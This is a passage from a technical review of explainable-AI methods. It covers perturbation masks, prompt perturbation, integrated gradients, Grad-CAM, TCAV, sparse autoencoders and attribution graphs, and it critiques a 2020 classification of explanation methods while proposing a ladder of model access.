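4. Add a correction, η × ΔV × Δp, where ΔV is the change in the mask's roughness since the last round, Δp is the change in the probability, and η sets the size of the correction.

Suppose 50 of 100 cells are on. If the masked image has a probability of 0.8 for "broccoli", the method keeps 40 of those cells on and switches on 10 others. If the probability is 0.2, it keeps 10 and switches on 40 others. The more of the evidence a mask preserves, the less the method changes it.

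The printed algorithm does not quite match this idea. A cell that was off has the value zero, and multiplying it by p leaves it at zero, so only the correction could make a newly selected cell visible. Thakur and Fischmeister write that the correction should be large when the probability barely changes, but a product that includes Δp is then close to zero. Anyone reproducing the method would have to guess what the original program did.

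They report that their method needs about 1,000 rounds, against about 5,000 for RISE. When they ran both methods for 5,000 rounds on pictures of honey bees, theirs levelled off in less than half the rounds RISE needed. Fewer queries save money if a vendor charges for each one, but they may not save much time, because each new mask depends on the previous answer, while RISE can run its masks in parallel.

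The scores below are percentages. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. MS-COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

| Base model and images | Insertion, 2020 method | Insertion, RISE | Deletion, 2020 method | Deletion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, MS-COCO | 75.53 | 73.71 | 1.80 | 4.14 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 63.16 | 60.32 | 11.48 | 13.04 |
| VGG16, MS-COCO | 64.64 | 62.88 | 4.49 | 5.00 |
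| VGG16, ImageNet | 58.72 | 59.47 | 12.23 | 12.66 |
| Inception V3, MS-COCO | 66.25 | 65.87 | 5.88 | 5.00 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 67.43 | 65.12 | 6.34 | 10.25 |

Thakur and Fischmeister write that their method outperforms the others on both datasets and all three networks, but their results only partly support this. Their method beats RISE in 10 of 12 comparisons of insertion and deletion scores, often by a small margin. RISE is better at insertion for VGG16 on ImageNet and at deletion for Inception V3 on MS-COCO. Their method has the best deletion score of all the methods they tested in only one of the six combinations of dataset and network. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, guided backpropagation, which uses gradients, has a deletion score of 3.54, better than their method's 11.48.

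These numbers are also hard to compare with earlier ones. Petsiuk and colleagues measured an insertion score of 72.67 for RISE, while Thakur and Fischmeister report 60.32 with the same network and dataset. LIME's scores differ even more, at 69.40 in the earlier paper and 45.89 in the later one. The two teams may have used different images or a different starting canvas. Such choices can evidently change a score by much more than the difference between RISE and the 2020 method.

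Another test, the pointing game, checks whether a map highlights the object that people have marked in the image. In the usual version, a map succeeds if its single most important point lies inside the marked box. Thakur and Fischmeister use the name for a different measure, the area shared by the map and the box divided by their combined area. They report being at least 5% more accurate than RISE on every network, but in their table RISE scores higher on VGG16, by 81.12 to 78.0. Their method scores higher on ResNet50, by 79.01 to 74.9, and on Inception V3, by 76.0 to 63.23. In either version, a map that correctly shows a classifier relying on the background would score poorly.

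### Maps that change between runs

Thakur and Fischmeister criticise perturbation methods for being inconsistent. They show two maps, made for the same photograph of broccoli with the same classifier and label, that highlight regions with no overlap. Both maps could be correct but incomplete. If either region is enough for the classifier to label the photograph as broccoli, a random search may find one region in one run and the other in the next.

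Their own method also starts from a random mask and makes random choices in every round. They report small standard deviations for its insertion and deletion scores, but the maps could still vary, because two maps that highlight different but equally useful regions would score about the same.

Thakur and Fischmeister add a second procedure to give a broader view of a prediction. It draws a box around the important region, has an image generator fill the box in different ways, and keeps the versions that the classifier still assigns to the same class. They call the kept versions alternate explanations. They demonstrate the procedure on one photograph of a lynx. Many of the kept versions had a dark patch near the nose and mouth, and they conclude that this area is essential. But the generator may tend to draw dark patches there. To rule that out, they would need to show that the rejected versions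 lacked the patch.

The abstract gives a classification accuracy of 89% for the reconstructed images. In the body, the average for the accepted lynx images is 64%, or 63.4% with a smaller box. The original photograph scored 62.15%, so "accuracy" seems to mean the probability that the classifier assigns to "lynx", averaged over images it had labelled correctly. If so, even the lower figures do not measure how often the procedure succeeds.

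### Changing the words given to a language model

Perturbation suits commercial language models because their users cannot see gradients or attention weights, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) notes. However, a language model has no single score to track as the input changes, and deleting a word often leaves an unnatural sentence.

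When the service returns probabilities, researchers can measure how much less likely the original answer becomes after they change the input. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes versions of occlusion and LIME that work this way. It also describes ReAgent, which replaces each token with plausible alternatives instead of deleting it. Changing one token at a time is slow for long inputs. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that read both images and text, ranks the tokens by importance and removes them in at most 20 groups.

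A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so when only the text of the answer is available, a difference between two answers may be due to chance rather than the changed input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare sets of answers. They swap a token for others with similar meanings, collect many answers to both the original and the altered prompt, and use a separate model to measure how similar the answers are. A token matters if answers to the two prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt do. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person in the question, which should have been irrelevant.

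This takes many queries. A prompt of 100 tokens, with five replacements for each and 20 answers to every version, needs 10,000 answers. The tests can also miss real effects if the samples are small. In a medical example, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable, but the result could equally mean that there were too few answers to detect an effect.

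Another difficulty is that the meaning of a sentence rarely comes from separate words. "Not" and "good" interact, much like a and c in the example. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looks for such interactions by masking random sets of words or sentences, running the language model on each version, and fitting a collection of small decision trees to the outputs. It then extracts the most important combinations from the trees. An earlier method, *SPEX* (2025), needed about 20,000 runs to find interactions among 100 features, and ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many. In a passage of 128 sentences, SPEX found that the strongest three-way interaction was between the three sentences people had marked as relevant.

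Butler and colleagues judge an explanation by how much of the variation in the masked outputs it predicts. By this measure, the Shapley values 4, 1 and 2 predict 68% of the variation in the eight outputs of f. The best linear fit predicts 84%, and an explanation that includes the interaction predicts all of it. Butler and colleagues report that, on long texts, SHAP can do worse than always guessing the average output. But their measure uses texts with random gaps, so a surrogate could score well without describing how the model treats ordinary prose.

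Natural-looking changes do not fully solve this problem, because language models process text in different units from those people read. According to the documentation of *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering prompts, a small typing error can split a familiar word into rare tokens. A change that a person barely notices may therefore give the model an unusual input.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how much this can distort a conclusion. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and in 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence of each question. The difference is too small to show any particular sensitivity to gender, although the first figure alone looks like evidence of gender bias.

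Yang and colleagues propose comparing each change to the input with a rewording that alters about the same number of tokens. They re-examined an earlier study of medical advice this way, which had concluded that two Llama models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for more colourful language on the smaller model. The data covered only 100 cases, and a rewording can itself change the meaning slightly, so the tests may have missed a weak gender effect.

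The comparison can still detect bias. When Yang and colleagues changed short biographies from male to female, a Qwen model's odds of answering "professor" rather than "nurse" fell by about 40%. The model was usually so confident that its answer stayed the same, and the swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily have missed the shift, because measuring it required the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not reveal.

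## Explaining from the model's parameters and internal signals

When a language model answers 36 + 59 with 95, we learn little about how it adds. It might have memorised the answer, carried the one as schoolchildren do, or combined several rough rules. Testing it on more sums would distinguish these methods only if they gave different answers to at least one of those sums.

The main argument for internal access is that a model's outputs alone may not determine the computation that produced them. Two computations that agree on every tested input may disagree on the next one, and an explanation of the computation itself could reveal that risk in advance. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (Akhtar, 2023) names activations and gradients as two internal signals that explanations can use. Older methods use these signals mainly to find which parts of the input matter, as perturbation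 does, and reveal little about the steps between input and output.

### Gradients and saturation

The simplest internal method is a gradient map, which scores each pixel by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel. One backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all pixels, whereas occlusion reruns the network for every position of the grey square.

A gradient describes only very small changes, however. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

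f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map assigns x no importance, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. An image classifier can saturate in the same way when its confidence in a class is already high, and its gradients may then highlight irrelevant pixels.

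Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. For real networks, averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line gives an approximation.

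Integrated gradients scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Shapley values have the same property, but the two methods can divide the total very differently. For the refused loan applicant and a baseline of no income and no debt, integrated gradients gives 10 for income and −10.5 for debt, while the Shapley values are 5.75 and −6.25. Both pairs add up to her score of −0.5. Integrated gradients raises income and debt together, so h₁ and h₂ are both active along the whole path. The Shapley calculation adds one at a time, so it evaluates the model on an applicant with an income and no debt. Sundararajan and colleagues find a similar disagreement for the function min(x₁, x₂) and concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

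They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness, and proves that the method is unique under four other sets of conditions. These results do not determine which baseline to use. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, so any black pixel in the photograph has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0 and gets a score of zero. The map therefore cannot show when a classifier has recognised a black cat by its fur.

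Sundararajan and colleagues also require that two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores. This makes sense for a loan applicant, who wants to know which facts counted against her, not how the vendor arranged its network. But it means integrated gradients cannot show whether a model memorised the answer to a sum or calculated it. The method needs internal access because gradients are quick to compute there, but it still describes the function the network computes.

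### Heat maps from activations

In the mid-2010s, researchers combined gradients with activations to explain convolutional networks, which were the standard image classifiers at the time. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, although people still publish variants. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a channel, a grid of activations that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. One channel might respond to ears and another to grass.

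Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM. It requires a network that averages each channel of its last convolutional layer to a single number and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those averages. The map for class c applies the same weights before averaging:

M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ fₖ(x, y)

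Here fₖ(x, y) is the activation of channel k at position (x, y), and wₖᶜ is that channel's weight for class c. Up to a constant factor, the values in the map add up to the class score, so the map shows exactly how much each position in the last layer contributed. Most networks of the time had further layers between the channels and the output, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain the networks. This raised VGGnet's error rate from 31.2% to 33.4%.

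*Grad-CAM* avoids the retraining by calculating the channel weights from gradients:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid for channel k, Z is the number of cells in the grid, and yᶜ is the score for the class. If the weights for "cat" are 0.5 for the ear channel and −0.2 for the grass channel, a cell with an ear activation of 4 and a grass activation of 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with an ear activation of 0 and a grass activation of 5 gets −1, which the ReLU changes to 0 because the map should show only evidence for the class.

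Grad-CAM works on any convolutional network, including those that write captions or answer questions about images. Its map is less exact than CAM's, because averaging the gradients can cancel a positive effect in one place against a negative effect in another. The map is also coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for VGG16. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, gives much sharper maps. But in a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals are almost identical, so it does not explain why the network chose one label over the other. Some gradient maps hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights.

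*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that passes a probability down from the chosen output instead of a gradient. Each neuron divides its share among the neurons that feed it through positive weights, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight. In the loan model, the whole share for approval would pass to h₁, because h₂ has a negative weight, and then to income. The map would omit debt, even though h₂ turned the applicant's score negative. A contrastive version also runs the procedure with the signs of the top weights reversed, which here sends everything through h₂ to debt. It then subtracts the second map from the first.

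### Testing for a concept

All these maps show where the evidence is but not what the network makes of it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user choose a concept and measure its effect on a class. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user takes these steps:

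1. Collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and record the activations they produce in one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, calculate S = ∇h · v, where ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move towards "striped".
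4. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero.

If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. This is positive, so the photograph counts in favour of stripes. If 90 of 100 photographs have a positive S, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In two widely used classifiers, the concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines.

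The score counts only the sign of S, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top-ranked pictures showed pinstripes, so the vector probably reflected suits as much as seniority. Users also have to think of the right concept. Someone who never suspected that the husky classifier relied on snow would not have collected pictures of snow.

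### Splitting activations into features

Researchers now widely use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts in language models without specifying those concepts in advance. The method addresses the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

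Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second concept is present, with a strength of 2, the activations are about (−1, 1.73). Both neurons are active, and neither identifies the concept on its own. Taking the dot product of the activations with each direction gives −1, 2 and −1, and a ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so the only nonzero value is the strength of the second concept.

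In a real model nobody knows the directions, so the autoencoder has to learn them. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how language models choose which language to write in, gives the usual formulas:

a = σ(W h + b)

ĥ = Σ a_f d_f + b′

The autoencoder converts the activations h into a long list of feature strengths a, and σ sets most of them to zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as ĥ by adding up the directions d_f of the remaining features. Training adjusts W, b, b′ and the directions so that ĥ stays close to h. The autoencoders in that study have at least tens of thousands of features, with a few hundred active at a time. A sparse autoencoder doesn't produce sentences as a verbaliser does, so people name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

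To check the reconstruction, researchers can run the rest of the base model from ĥ instead of h and compare the outputs, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes. Similar outputs do not show that the features with convincing names produce the model's answer. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, using sentences to complete such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The full autoencoder explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the fifteen features that responded to particular names explained only 31%. With all fifteen removed, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the prompts.

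Removing a name feature reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one by about 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. But the features that responded most exclusively to one name tended to have weaker effects, and rewording the prompts weakened the effects even where the features still responded. These results come from one task on a small, old model, so the figures may not carry over to current models. Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing it will change the model's behaviour, and that they are a better guide than its label.

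Features can also be less stable than their names imply. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that a feature can seem clear from its strongest examples but fail to respond when somebody rewords the text without changing its meaning. These failures were concentrated in rare features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder can perform well on standard measures even when its features aren't reproducible. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that people may find a feature useful for a task, such as filtering texts, that the feature doesn't perform in the base model.

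### Following one attribution graph

An attribution graph draws arrows between the features active on a single prompt to show how one leads to another, which a list of those features does not show. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Language models contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what an MLP layer will output from what goes into it. Its features can therefore stand in for the layer's neurons. In their cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers too. For each prompt they add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the real outputs, and they copy the attention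 patterns from the base model. With those held fixed, each feature acts on later features linearly, so the weight of an arrow is simply

arrow = strength of the source feature × connection to the target feature

The arrows entering a feature add up to its value before σ is applied. A short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a pruning step keeps only those with the most influence on the output.

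Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers grouped features with related meanings by hand, and the graph then showed these connections:

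- Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
- Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
- The Texas features and the capital features together activate features that promote the word "Austin".

The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to have used both routes at once.

These findings describe the replacement model built from the transcoder, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on the base model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model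 answered "Sacramento".

The swap is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step about Texas. Asking the model questions could have shown that it can identify the state Dallas is in, but not that it used this information here. The experiment is still coarse, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and pushed them well below zero instead of just switching them off. In such experiments, they also usually pick the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. The result does not show how much of the answer came from each route.

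Ameisen and colleagues used the same technique to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one path that works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and another that estimates the sum as near 92. Together, the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, which this account does not neatly predict.

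### How much the graphs account for

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are the successes, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does. For rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases they examined.

A stricter test replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder and leaves out the error nodes that would correct it. When Ameisen and colleagues tested an 18-layer research model this way, the version with their largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the base model for 50% of prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the base model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text.

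Two other scores measure how much of a graph's influence passes through features rather than uninterpretable error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the average share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence. It defines replacement as the share of paths from the prompt to the output that pass only through features. In a three-step chain where each node gets 90% of its input from the previous node and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

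For one example graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Pruning a graph until a person can read it lowers the scores. In another example, their graph had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70 after default pruning. The remaining error nodes can also matter to how the model works. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes graphs made from sparse autoencoders in which removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model.

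Neither score covers attention, so a completeness of 0.80 does not mean that a graph explains 80% of the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model had recognised the right date. The model did this through its attention patterns, which the method copies without explaining. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

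A graph can also score well and still predict interventions badly. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the base model and in its replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (November 2026) measured a related problem in graphs made from sparse autoencoders. Standard graphs had errors of 0.564 and 0.790 in two settings, while a corrected type called a margin graph had errors of only 0.033 and 0.017. But on the same tests, building a margin graph to predict the effects took longer than recomputing them exactly.

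Goodfire, an outside group, reproduced part of the approach in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. The replication confirms that cross-layer transcoders can find interesting structure in language models, but also hints that different transcoders may represent the same mechanism differently. Other researchers have used the graphs to trace how a model builds up the directions that linear classifiers, like those in TCAV, detect in its activations (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

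### What internal access costs

Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation because their company owns the model. An outside auditor of a commercial model usually sees only its replies, and would have to study an openly released model to examine internal signals. Public sparse autoencoders exist for several open models, including some from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, but findings from an open model may not apply to the commercial one.

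The methods also depend on how the base model is built. CAM needs a particular final layer, Grad-CAM needs convolutional channels, and excitation backpropagation needs activations with a known minimum. A transcoder works only with the model it was trained on, so a company that replaces its model has to train a new transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. After that, each new graph takes much less computation.

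Someone has to name the features again for each prompt, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Features are also often narrower than the concept a person has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. A person has to decide which features to combine into one "say during" node, because the researchers found no automatic method that did this well enough.

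People also mislabel features. In the study of addition, the researchers at first thought that a feature detected sums ending in 5, when it actually detected a 6 and a 9. They could correct the mistake because they could run the model on every sum of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when the feature was active. Researchers can't list every relevant input in this way for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

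*ADAG* (2026) automatically groups features by their role in the graph and then describes each group. This saves labour, but somebody still has to check the descriptions against the model.

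## How well the classification sorts actual methods

Attribution graphs are hard to place in Thakur and Fischmeister's classification. They trace a model's activations, so they seem to belong with the methods that use internal signals. But building one requires a transcoder, a separate trained model, so they could also count as third-party explainers. Many other methods also fit two categories.

### Learned masks

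Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's learned masks, published in 2017, combine perturbation with internal access. The method looks for a small part of an image whose removal greatly reduces the score for a class. Each cell of the mask has a value between 1, which keeps that part of the image, and 0, which replaces it with blur, noise or a plain colour. A program then adjusts the values to minimise

cost = λ × amount removed + class score

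where λ is the price of removing one cell. A further term keeps the mask smooth.

Take the three-feature model f = 2a + b + 4ac, with all features present and λ = 1.5. If *m* stands for the mask values, the cost is

1.5 × (3 − mₐ − m_b − m_c) + 2mₐ + m_b + 4mₐm_c

With nothing removed, the loss is 7 and its gradients are 4.5 for a, −0.5 for b and 2.5 for c. Lowering a mask value reduces the loss if its gradient is positive, so the values for a and c start to fall while b's stays the same. Once mₐ drops below 0.375, c adds less to the output than the penalty for removing it, so its value rises again. The final mask removes only a, which lowers the output from 7 to 1 and the loss to 2.5.

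Someone with query access could find the same mask by comparing all eight combinations, but a mask with 784 cells has far too many combinations to compare. Estimating the gradients by queries would still take about 784 runs at every step, while internal access requires only one forward and one backward pass. The gradients therefore make the search practical without changing its goal. Thakur and Fischmeister's own search for a mask is very similar, yet only learned masks are classified as intrusive.

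### Eleven methods and three questions

| Method | Trains a separate model? | Changes inputs? | Reads internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird explainer | Yes, a sentence writer | No | Activations |
| Trepan | Yes, a decision tree | Yes, generates new ones | No |
| LIME | Yes, a linear model per input | Yes | No |
| RISE | No | Yes | No |
| Learned masks | No | Yes | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | No | Yes, blends input and baseline | Gradients |
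| Grad-CAM | No | No | Activations and gradients |
| TCAV | Yes, a linear classifier per concept | No | Activations and gradients |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes, two language models | No | Activations |
| Attribution graph | Yes, a transcoder | No | Activations and weights |
| Weight oracle | Yes, a language model | No | Weights |

Only RISE and Grad-CAM have a single "yes". A different selection of methods would change the count, since occlusion and plain gradient maps also belong to one category each. But LIME, one of the best-known explanation methods, does not belong to a single category. Thakur and Fischmeister discuss it among the methods that justify an output directly, although it fits a separate model to perturbed inputs.

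They also cite TCAV as a third-party explainer. This may be an error in the reference numbers, because the sentences that follow describe the bird explainer and the system that answers questions about images. TCAV trains a separate classifier, but it needs the base model's activations and gradients. Even the bird explainer, their main example of the category, is classified differently elsewhere. Schwalbe and Finzel list it among self-explaining models, which produce explanations as an additional output.

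The classification combines three largely independent questions: whether somebody trains another model, which inputs the base model runs on, and what its owner must disclose. Seven of the eleven methods train a separate model, but the access they need ranges from only the base model's decisions, for Trepan, to every parameter, for a weight oracle. Thakur and Fischmeister object that third-party explainers depend on explanations written by people, but this applies to only one of the seven, the bird explainer.

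Whether a method trains a model can depend on its implementation. Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by fitting a linear surrogate, but averaging each feature's contribution over every order of adding features gives the same values without fitting a model.

### Earlier and rival classifications

Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks had separated these questions by 1995, when Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published their classification. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the classification as comparing methods by the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, how much of the network's internal structure the method uses, and whether it requires a particular architecture or training procedure.

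Andrews and colleagues used three terms to describe whether and how a method examines the inside of a network. Decompositional methods extract a rule for each unit and combine the rules. Pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

In the loan model, for example, a decompositional method would find that h₁ is active when income exceeds debt, that h₂ is active when debt exceeds half of income, and that the bank approves when 1.5h₁ exceeds h₂. Combining these rules gives the exact condition for approval, income above 1.4 times debt, which Trepan can only approximate.

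Decompositional extraction soon requires too much computation as the number of inputs grows. SUBSET, an early algorithm, looks for every combination of incoming connections that can switch a unit on. The number of combinations doubles with each input, as Duch points out in the lecture notes *Understanding the data*, so a unit with 20 inputs has more than a million. El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on rule extraction and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks.

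The three terms also did not cover every method. Zhou's *Rule Extraction* (2004) recounts that Tickle and colleagues added a fourth, "compositional", in 1998 for methods that turn networks with feedback loops into step-by-step automata. Zhou also argues that researchers had confused two purposes. If a network misclassifies an example, an extracted rule can match the network's output or the correct answer, but not both, and classifying methods by access cannot determine which it should match. A bank that wants a readable replacement for its network should prefer the correct answer, while one that wants to explain its network needs the rule to repeat the mistake.

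More recent surveys usually distinguish model-agnostic methods, which need only a model's inputs and outputs, from model-specific methods, which depend on its internals or architecture. Schwalbe and Finzel treat these terms as modern names for "pedagogical" and "decompositional". Their portability scale adds a hybrid class for methods that need some intermediate outputs but not the full architecture. Learned masks are model-specific in this scheme because the search for a mask uses backpropagation.

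The classification is simple and usually easy to apply, but it merges two things that Andrews and colleagues kept apart, seeing a network's internals and having to change the network. CAM and Grad-CAM are both model-specific, but CAM may require the owner to retrain the network and Grad-CAM does not, so an owner might well agree to Grad-CAM and refuse CAM.

*The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) seeks a common standard for industry and sorts methods by whether they apply before, during or after modelling. It places LIME and SHAP after modelling, as approximations, and DeepLIFT before modelling, because it varies the data. But DeepLIFT compares a network's activations on an input with those on a reference input, which requires a trained network, so the stages overlap as badly as the categories published the same year.

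In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) choose explanation methods according to who needs the explanation. They rate each method on four separate scales: whether it explains one output or the whole model, whether it describes behaviour or mechanism, how much internal access it needs, and how much computation it takes. They recommend counterfactuals, which describe changes that would have led to another decision, for applicants and loan officers, for example, and circuit tracing for developers. Because they rate access separately, they can classify LIME without difficulty.

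In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) criticise most surveys for concentrating on a model's predictions. They want explanations to cover the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process and the quality of the model as well. This wider view would help a refused applicant whose file contained a clerk's error, because no method in the table examines how the debt got into her file.

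### A ladder of access

The division between query access and internal access hides differences that matter in practice. A finer scale asks what the model's owner discloses:

| Disclosed | What it makes possible | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Finding changes that reverse a decision | Trepan, counterfactuals |
| Scores | Measuring effects too small to reverse a decision | LIME, RISE, Shapley values |
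| Gradients | Measuring sensitivity to every feature at once | Integrated gradients, learned masks |
| Activations | Studying the steps between input and output | Bird explainer; with gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV |
| Weights | Analysing the function without choosing inputs | Decompositional rules, weight oracles, proofs |
| Training data | Tracing behaviour to the examples behind it | Influence functions |

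Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how much individual training examples affect a model's outputs. They require the model's weights as well as the training data.

The order is only partly fixed. Someone who has the weights and knows the architecture can calculate the labels, scores, gradients and activations for any input, but may not have the training data, since many developers publish a model's weights without it. Gradients could also come before or after activations in the order, because an owner can disclose either one alone.

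People can sometimes make up for missing access with more queries. The refused loan applicant sees only a label. She could learn that an income of 50,000 dollars would have led to approval, then keep halving the gap between that and her own 40,000. Seven more queries would locate the threshold of 42,000 dollars to within about 80 dollars. If she could see scores, two extra queries would give her both gradients. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 numbers, so estimating its gradients this way would take about that many queries.

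Building a method may require more access than using it. Training a natural language autoencoder, for example, requires the base model's weights, because both halves of the autoencoder start as copies of that model.

The best argument for sorting methods by access is that it shows people which ones they can use, and the ladder supports this. A bank that rents a model and receives only scores can rule out eight of the eleven methods, whatever their merits. A regulator can work out what access to demand from a vendor before choosing a method. Thakur and Fischmeister's simpler distinction between intrusive and non-intrusive methods already provides much of this guidance, and does so better than their categories, though it needs finer levels.

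### Explanations that a model gives of itself

The 2020 classification leaves out interpretable models and asking the base model for its reasons. Asking a language model requires no second model, altered input or internal access. The second omission is understandable, since the classification was mainly about image classifiers, which cannot answer such questions.

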